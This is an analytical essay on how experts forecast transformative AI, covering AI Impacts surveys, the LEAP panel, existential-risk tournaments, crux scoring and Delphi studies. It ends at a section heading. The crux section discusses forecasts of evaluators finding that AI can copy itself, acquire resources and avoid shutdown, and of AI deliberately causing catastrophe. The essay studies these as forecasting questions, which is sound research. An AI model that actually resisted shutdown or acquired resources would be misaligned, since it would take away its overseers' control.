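For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research. About 15%, or 2,778, replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organisers tried to avoid getting an unusual group of respondents by paying them and by giving the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially keen to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey.

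The organisers also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Women had responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84% of it. Those who studied in Asia expect AI to match people sooner, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

These checks are better than most surveys attempt, but they can't show what the 85% who didn't reply think. The fourth survey, from December 2024, had an even lower response rate. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, and the analysis used 1,580 of those replies after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on.

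That gap may matter a lot. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories.

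People who volunteer for a survey can differ even more from those chosen to take one. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an open online survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. That is 12 years earlier than the date from AI Impacts' latest survey, though AI Impacts also counts physical tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the open survey helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", so its median is a poor guide to what AI researchers generally believe.

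### Two questions that should have one answer

Earlier surveys also found a gap between the dates for automating all tasks and automating all occupations, which AI Impacts calls *full automation of labour*. In the latest survey the gap was 56 years. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each milestone a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
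|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Differences between respondents can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Slow adoption can't explain it either, because both questions are only about what is feasible.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list some differences between the questions that might have contributed to the gap between the answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider four jobs, including surgeon, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate, they may well have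 given a later date for automating all occupations.

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the forecast date 69 years later. By comparison, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

Even for the same milestone, people give different dates depending on whether they are asked for a number of years or a probability. Half the respondents were given probabilities and estimated the years to reach them, while the rest estimated the probability within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers for all tasks. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only for 40 years.

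As a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the way to human level their own field had come since they started working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years. The 2023 survey alone therefore gives four estimates of how long it will be until AI has an even chance of matching people: 17 years (all tasks, respondents supply the year), 19 years (extrapolation), 34 years (all tasks, respondents supply the probability) and 93 years (all occupations).

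Most readers hear only about the earlier dates, which are those for tasks. Adamczewski found that these figures had spread far more widely than those for occupations, although the researchers gave both equal prominence in the paper. AI Impacts had contributed to this by leading with the date for tasks in *2022 AI expert survey results*, where it admitted that leaving out the occupation question was biased.

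The surveys are more useful for showing how forecasts change, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical. Since 2022, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations have moved closer by 18 and 66 years respectively. Researchers do seem to expect human-level AI sooner than they did, though nobody can say which year they expect it.

### From thousands of answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average the curves' probabilities for each year. The headline year, 2047, is when that average reaches 50%.

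An average can describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 39%, but none of the five gave an answer near 39%. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100, with one large cluster of respondents close to zero and another close to certainty.

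Other ways of combining the answers have problems too. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people give enormous numbers. For the number of years until full automation has an even chance of having happened, the mean answer was 784,000 and the median was 70. The geometric average of odds, which worked well for A and B, fails here because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 100% in any given year, and a single such curve pulls the average close to the same extreme.

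Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very little confidence that it is better than the mean. He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date is hard to interpret because it is a compromise between two sets of answers that contradict each other. His other change, showing how far apart the individual forecasts are, is more helpful. A quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

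### A panel that keeps coming back

A survey every year or two can't show how individuals change their minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute asks the same people new questions about once a month and plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute chose the kind of experts policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

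The experts put real effort into the surveys, spending a median of 44 minutes on each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 82% of the panel, answered the second survey. That response rate is far higher than AI Impacts gets, but LEAP's panelists had already agreed to take part.

Most of the questions are about things that will eventually be measurable. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. On such questions, panellists also give a low and a high figure. They think there is a 25% chance that the true value will be below the low figure and a 25% chance that it will be above the high one.

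Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and produced 1.7 million words in the first three waves. These explanations can reveal disagreements that the forecasts don't show. In the fourth wave, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the value of AI companies and the construction of data centres. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some saw a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring. Because their reasons differ so much, they will probably disagree again as soon as share prices fall.

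Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between professions, including economists and people in the AI industry, in how fast they expect AI to progress. Few of these differences were statistically significant. But only 20 of the 339 experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, too few to reveal much about the divide between laboratories and universities that Field and colleagues found. The panel's median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of those companies do.

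### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each

Experts' forecasts can differ widely because each expert is confident in a different answer, or because each is very unsure. LEAP panellists give a range as well as a best guess, which makes it possible to separate the two. Across all the questions that allowed a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to differences between experts and 49% to the experts' own uncertainty.

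Suppose two experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. One thinks 5% and 15% are equally likely, and the other thinks 15% and 25% are equally likely. Statisticians measure variation by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean.

- Each expert's two outcomes lie 5 points from that expert's own midpoint, so the variance within each expert is 5² = 25.
- The experts' midpoints, 10% and 20%, lie 5 points from their shared average of 15%, so the variance between experts is also 25.
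- Together the four outcomes are 5, 15, 15 and 25. Their variance around 15 is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50, the sum of the other two.

Now suppose the experts talk and agree on a midpoint of 15%, but each remains as unsure as before. The variance falls from 50 to 25, but the typical distance from the middle, which is the square root of the variance, falls only from about 7 points to 5. If the panel's 51% holds generally, complete agreement among the experts would make their combined forecast only about 30% narrower.

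The split is an average over many questions, and it depends on how the institute turned a few figures from each person into a full distribution. On some questions the experts disagreed widely. A year before AI solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, a quarter of them put the chance of that happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### What nine months of news changed

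In Wave 8, conducted in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The question uses the *Technological Richter Scale*, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at Level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at Level 8, a "technology of the century", agriculture is at Level 9, and the rise of humans is at Level 10. Panellists divide 100% probability among the levels, and the institute calculates each person's average level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these means for people who answered both times.

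| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between the experts' average and the superforecasters' average fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because both averages rose and the superforecasters' rose more. The gap between experts and the public grew.

A change in the average forecast doesn't show whether individuals converged. If three people move from 7, 8 and 9 to 7.2, 8.2 and 9.2, their average rises by 0.2 but they disagree as much as before. After the same nine months of news, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a point. Some of this movement may be noise, because few people can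 remember exactly how they used such a vague scale the year before.

One sign that experts moved closer together is that the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But two people can choose the same level and still give very different chances to the other levels. To show convergence, the institute would have to report the spread of individual forecasts both times. On the published figures, the change looks more like a small shared shift than a growing consensus.

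Murphy and colleagues put the industrial revolution at Level 9, so Levels 9 and 10 together come close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. In the summer of 2025, experts on average gave a 32% chance of Level 9 or 10 by 2040. In the spring of 2026, they gave 35%, and superforecasters gave about 32%.

In wave 8, the institute also asked about AGI, which it defined strictly. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much to run as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of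 2047.

It would be easy to report 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not, but it applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because one can't strictly multiply medians.)

Superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. They also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts said 2030. But superforecasters expected AI to affect society a little less than experts did. This fits the pilot study with METR, in which the two groups disagreed mostly about what fast AI progress would do to the world.

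The Forecasting Research Institute later devoted Wave 9 to catastrophes and other major risks, and Wave 10, in June and July, to possible benefits. Neither set of published highlights includes new medians for AGI or the Richter scale. The Wave 8 figures predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic, and may well be out of date.

### The trouble with three scenarios

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

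Critics pointed out that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option. One critic put the chance of AI having the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at less than one in a thousand. One of the researchers replied that some respondents thought AI already had them. The institute answered that panellists had to choose the scenario that *best matched* reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. It agreed that the report should have made this clear.

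A more serious problem was that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was.

Suppose a panellist gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it comes true and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. On average, the panellist should expect 36% of colleagues to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). If a panellist with the same expectations about colleagues answered 23%, they would have to believe that rapid progress was only about 4% likely. The answer equals the probability only if the panellist expects everyone to agree afterwards about what happened, which would be odd to expect because the panel disagrees even about the present.

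The best answer depends on the scoring rule. In this example it is 36% if the institute penalises the square of the error, but 20% if it penalises the absolute error. Few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". But it defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes, because those predictions can be scored against the actual votes in 2030, whereas a private opinion about whether progress was rapid can't be scored. It also argued that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. The institute's main findings rested on many other questions.

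These are good reasons to include such a question, but correcting the description can't fix the answers already given. Some panellists probably gave their own probability and others a predicted share, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. The critics suggested asking for both, which would make the survey longer but show what each expert believes.

Later waves have made better use of the scenarios by asking experts what would happen if one came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports what panellists expect if progress is rapid, so their answers don't depend on how likely they think that is. Even in that scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of 10%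 or more. Many experts apparently think AI could do everything in the rapid scenario without causing explosive growth.

### Letting a majority decide that AGI exists

Wave 8's question about AGI also depends on the panel's future opinion, but it avoids the earlier mistake. The answer is the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree, an event that either happens or doesn't.

There is no accepted test for AGI, so LEAP specifies a definition and uses a majority vote to decide whether it has been met. The definition's strictness matters because the researchers in the Cybernews survey who said that AGI already exists were using a much looser one.

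The forecasts still depend partly on how respondents expect the panel to judge. Someone who is certain that AGI will come, but thinks that experts will keep raising their standards, could answer 80%. So could someone who has more doubts about the technology but expects the panel to be easily impressed. The forecast date is also when the panel agrees, which may be well after the first system meets the definition. A person who expects such a system in 2030 could consistently give a later year if they think most of their colleagues will be slow to accept it.

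The panel is due to end in 2028. If the median forecast of 2050 is right, there will be no panel to vote unless the institute extends it with new members, and the result of the vote could then depend on whom the institute recruits.

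## Making opponents argue: adversarial collaboration and Delphi studies

LEAP's panellists explain their forecasts in writing, but they don't have to respond to each other's explanations. Other projects require experts to do so. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a study together to test their competing predictions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports that the method has many admirers in principle. In a *Delphi study*, experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds after seeing what the others wrote. The most detailed adversarial work on AI was about how likely a catastrophe is rather than when transformative AI will arrive, but some of its findings also apply to timelines.

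### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then worked in mixed teams. Finally, each team reviewed another team's forecasts and reasons. The teams competed for cash prizes, and participants also had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would produce good shared forecasts.

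The two groups still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both forecasts were too late.

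Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when events are too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first observation is weak evidence, because anyone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet would forecast the same way. The second is stronger, because it suggests that these people misjudged what others thought.

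Critics of the tournament had simpler explanations. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant reported that team discussion faded over the months, and another noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

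### Eleven against eleven

The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023, partly to test these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for that estimate. The concerned group was 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, had recommended many of them. Because the organisers picked people from both ends of the range, the study can show whether strong opponents change their minds, but not how far apart experts usually are.

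Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the online forum when people became combative.

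Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
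| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved toward the other side. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and these three would probably have changed their minds without the study. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

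Scientists who try adversarial collaboration in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked them whether the work had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists could run an experiment together, while the AI participants could only agree on what to watch for and wait, mostly until 2030.

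### Four possible causes

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the groups hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other. The hours participants put in count against this. So does a survey at the end, in which participants named the best arguments on each side, because their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written.

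However, the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out an important argument, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary. The missing argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, came first on the concerned group's list.

It matters because each side multiplied probabilities but assumed a different default outcome. Suppose extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance given the ones before. The risk is then 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Suppose instead that survival requires four things to go right, each with an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the risk is 59%. Both calculations look careful, and nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed default. So I doubt that misunderstanding explains most of the gap, but the survey doesn't completely rule it out.

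The groups also differed, sometimes by a lot, in what they expected to happen by 2030, which could have explained their disagreement. But no single near-term event they considered would have removed more than about 5 to 10% of it.

Different long-run expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They also largely agreed that AI might eventually go badly wrong. The next table gives their median probabilities of at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

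| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians.) A good part of the dispute about danger was therefore about timing. But the groups still differed enormously on the narrower question of whether an AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, with medians of 12% and 0.02%.

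The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to reason in general. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought precedents were a poor guide to something so new, or chose different ones, such as the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than they are.

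This seems right as a description, but it may apply only to AI. Another reader of the summary suggested that the concerned group relies on long arguments because it is predicting a break with history, not because it likes such arguments in general. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people debate another subject.

### How to score a crux

For each possible crux, participants gave their overall probability of catastrophe, the probability of the crux event, and the probability of catastrophe if the event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute has published these numbers in *adversarial-collab*. The probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen follows from them, because the two conditional forecasts must average out to the overall one. For instance, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave catastrophe a 3% chance and a certain level of AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15%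 chance. Her forecast of catastrophe would still be 3% if the attacks happened, so it must also be 3% if they don't, which makes the question useless as a crux for her.

To see how a useful question works, suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. The sceptic gives the crux event a 10% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk to 5% if it happened and lower it to 0.56% if it didn't. The concerned person gives the event a 40% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk to 40% if it happened and lower it to 15% if it didn't.

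The two people's forecasts are now 24 percentage points apart. If the event happens, the gap grows to 35 points, even though both agree that the event is a bad sign and the sceptic's forecast rises fivefold. If the event doesn't happen, the gap shrinks to 14.4 points.

The expected gap depends on how likely the event is, which is itself in dispute. The study combines the two estimates by taking the geometric average of their odds. Here the odds are 1:9 and 2:3, which gives a combined probability of 21.4%:

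*expected gap = 0.214 × 35 + 0.786 × 14.4 = 18.8 points*

So the answer should cut the gap by about 5 points, although a "yes" would widen it.

Rosenberg and colleagues actually score cruxes on a logarithmic scale, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They ask how much each person would gain, under a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. For two forecasts *p* and *q*, the two gains add up to

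*disagreement = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)*

| | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in points | Disagreement (natural logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 25% | 24 | 0.84 |
| If the event happens | 5% | 40% | 35 | 0.89 |
| If it doesn't | 0.56% | 15% | 14.4 | 0.50 |
| Expected | | | 18.8 | 0.58 |

On this scale, a "yes" increases the disagreement only slightly, and learning the answer should reduce it by 31%. The study calls this expected reduction the *value of discrimination*.

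Neither person expects their own forecast to change on average, since that would break the Reflection rule that Dorst describes, but each expects the other's to change. Based on their own 10%, the sceptic expects the concerned person's forecast to fall from 25% to 17.5% on average. Based on their own 40%, the concerned person expects the sceptic's to rise from 1% to 2.3%.

This only works because they disagree about how likely the event is. If both gave it the same probability, each person's forecast would stay the same on average, and the expected gap couldn't shrink on either scale. The concerned person also has to be the one who thinks the alarming answer is more likely. People looking for a crux therefore need an event that both sides would take seriously but only one side expects.

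### What the best question achieved

The best near-term crux in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The table compares it with some other cruxes. The last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of opponents.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Change in disagreement |
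|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | −1.4% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about aligning AI accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 5% | +2.0% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

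For the evaluators' question, the median pair was a sceptic called Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%. Their gap of 22.7 points would grow to about 30 if the evaluators found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected cut of 1.2 points. They seem to have applied the 5.4% from the logarithmic scale to the gap, whereas a probability-weighted average of the two outcomes gives a cut of about 1.0. Either cut is very small, and most of it would come from the concerned side lowering its forecast if the evaluators didn't find these abilities.

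One reason is that a person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if the evaluators found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Blake gave it a 15% chance but would have moved only from 0.2% to 0.22%.

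Events before 2030 may also reveal little about the following seven decades. And the two sides may interpret the same question differently. Someone who expects dangerous AI may take "an AI resists shutdown" to mean a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that technically fits the wording.

The question about alignment researchers went wrong for a different reason, which is trust. If those researchers became less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic wouldn't react. Since the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, the concerned group will most likely become slightly more worried, while the sceptics' views won't change. For each group, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants would take a change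 of mind by someone they trust as a sign that good evidence had appeared, and weren't planning simply to follow the crowd.

### Looking for better questions

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, tested 33 of them with ten-minute forecasts and studied four in more depth. Several popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would have changed their forecast if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if AI wrote published review articles and bestselling apps by itself. Participants' brief explanations suggest that they found 4% growth neither very surprising nor very closely tied to AI. A question about AI solving novel mathematical problems was little better. The median sceptic's forecast would be 0.12% if AI solved them and 0.10% if it didn't, and the median concerned participant would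 be slightly *less* worried if it did.

Participants also considered only one event at a time, so the study doesn't show what they would think if AI both evaded shutdown and began improving its own software. These events are probably connected, and both together might move a sceptic much further than either alone.

*Conditional trees* can deal with such combinations. The organisers ask an expert which early event would change their forecast most. They then ask which event would be the next most informative if the first one happens, and which would be if it doesn't. Each branch ends in a probability for the main question. The Forecasting Research Institute has built such a tree about AI risk from AI experts' forecasts, and used some of the experts' suggestions in the 2023 study.

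Suppose observer A gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. A first asks whether, by the end of 2027, reviewers will accept AI agents' research papers as often as those of experienced scientists. A thinks this is 30% likely, and would raise the estimate for transformative AI to 40% if it happened and lower it to 11.4% if it didn't. If it does happen, the next question might be whether AI research then becomes three times as fast, and the answer could move A's estimate up to 60% or down to 20%. If it doesn't, a question about speed is less informative, and it may be better to ask whether agents can learn a job over several months. Observer B can give probabilities for the same tree of questions, and the two can see at which branch their estimates diverge.

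AI systems may soon take over some of the search for cruxes. *CruxBench* (2026) tests how well they can propose cruxes for a given question. One of its examples, for the question of whether the US will have a recession within two years, is whether investment in AI data centres will level off or shrink in the next six months. An AI can easily suggest thousands of candidates, but people on both sides still have to say how they would react to each one.

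### From danger to dates

The percentages from the 2023 study don't measure disagreement about timelines, because two people can expect transformative AI in the same year and disagree about whether it will kill anyone. But the participants also answered some questions about dates. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every concerned participant gave a higher probability of such growth than every sceptic.

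The sceptics gave these answers even though they saw a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. They explained that a long tail of important tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might not use the technology widely. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, while the concerned group gave 4%. This disagreement resembles the one between *AI 2027* and the normal-technology view. The two sides in that dispute also found it easier to agree about the next few years than about later ones.

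Even if the participants had agreed on a date for explosive growth, they would still have disagreed about risk. Of the 22, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took the growth as proof that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a warning of danger to come.

The scoring method can be applied to timelines unchanged, and should work better there than it did on catastrophe. A forecast of 20% has far more room to move than one of 0.1%, and events by 2030 are better evidence about 2035 than about 2100. Feedback also comes sooner, which should help if Karger and colleagues are right that people reason worse when they don't risk being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. But the sceptics' trust in slow change and the concerned group's distrust of precedents would be just as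 much of an obstacle.

### Delphi studies

Delphi studies do nearly the opposite and keep the experts apart. Researchers at RAND developed the method in a project that began in 1948, to help the US Air Force predict how technology would affect warfare. According to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, they wanted a reliable expert consensus to use in place of evidence that didn't exist. Anyone forecasting transformative AI faces the same lack of evidence.

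OTexts' *The Delphi method* describes the usual steps. A facilitator gives a panel of experts the same questions and collects their forecasts and reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, and the experts reconsider their answers, several times if necessary, until they agree well enough. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public or defend an earlier answer out of pride.

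But a study that continues until people agree will tend to find agreement. Suppose five experts date AGI to 2030, 2033, 2038, 2060 and 2090. After seeing that the median is 2038, they answer 2032, 2034, 2038, 2050 and 2060 in the next round. The range has shrunk from 60 years to 28, but the median is the same, and the experts may have learned nothing except what the others think.

Experts in a Delphi study often move towards the group's forecast once they see it. Those who favour conciliation would say this can be reasonable if the other experts know something. It can also be conformity, and the final numbers look the same in both cases. An organiser could tell the two apart by showing half the panel only the arguments and the other half only the numbers. If the second half converges just as much, the arguments probably aren't what makes panels converge.

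Delphi studies also differ in how they define consensus, and they tend to lose the conditions that experts attach to their answers, according to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025). For example, the answer "2035, if the supply of chips keeps growing" may appear in the summary as "2035". The paper proposes using generative AI, under expert supervision, to keep more of this detail. It also proposes sorting results into strong, conditional, operational and divergent consensus instead of relying only on the percentage of experts who agree.

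Researchers have applied the Delphi method to AI many times. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues that covers 13 Delphi studies. For a larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) consulted 272 international experts. They named information, finance and national security as the sectors most vulnerable to most of the risks. A ranking like this can help a government decide where to look first, but it isn't a forecast of when anything will happen.

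Some researchers now use the rounds to map disagreement instead of reducing it, a method they call a *policy Delphi*. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024, with two rounds of questions about the future of AI governance. The researchers classed the consensus on each statement as high, medium or low, and used the experts' written answers to work out why they had chosen their ratings. Sarma and colleagues also think structured disagreement matters more than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. A Delphi panel that reports only a single year for AGI leaves out this information.

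## Scoring forecasts: track records, markets and bets

Experts can still be wrong after arguing for eight weeks or agreeing on a date through several Delphi rounds. Another way to choose between experts is to wait and then give more weight to those who predicted events better. Bayes' rule supports this. If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 20%, and it happens, the odds that the first understands the subject better should triple. If both give it 60%, the outcome gives us no new reason to trust one over the other.

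### How to score a probability

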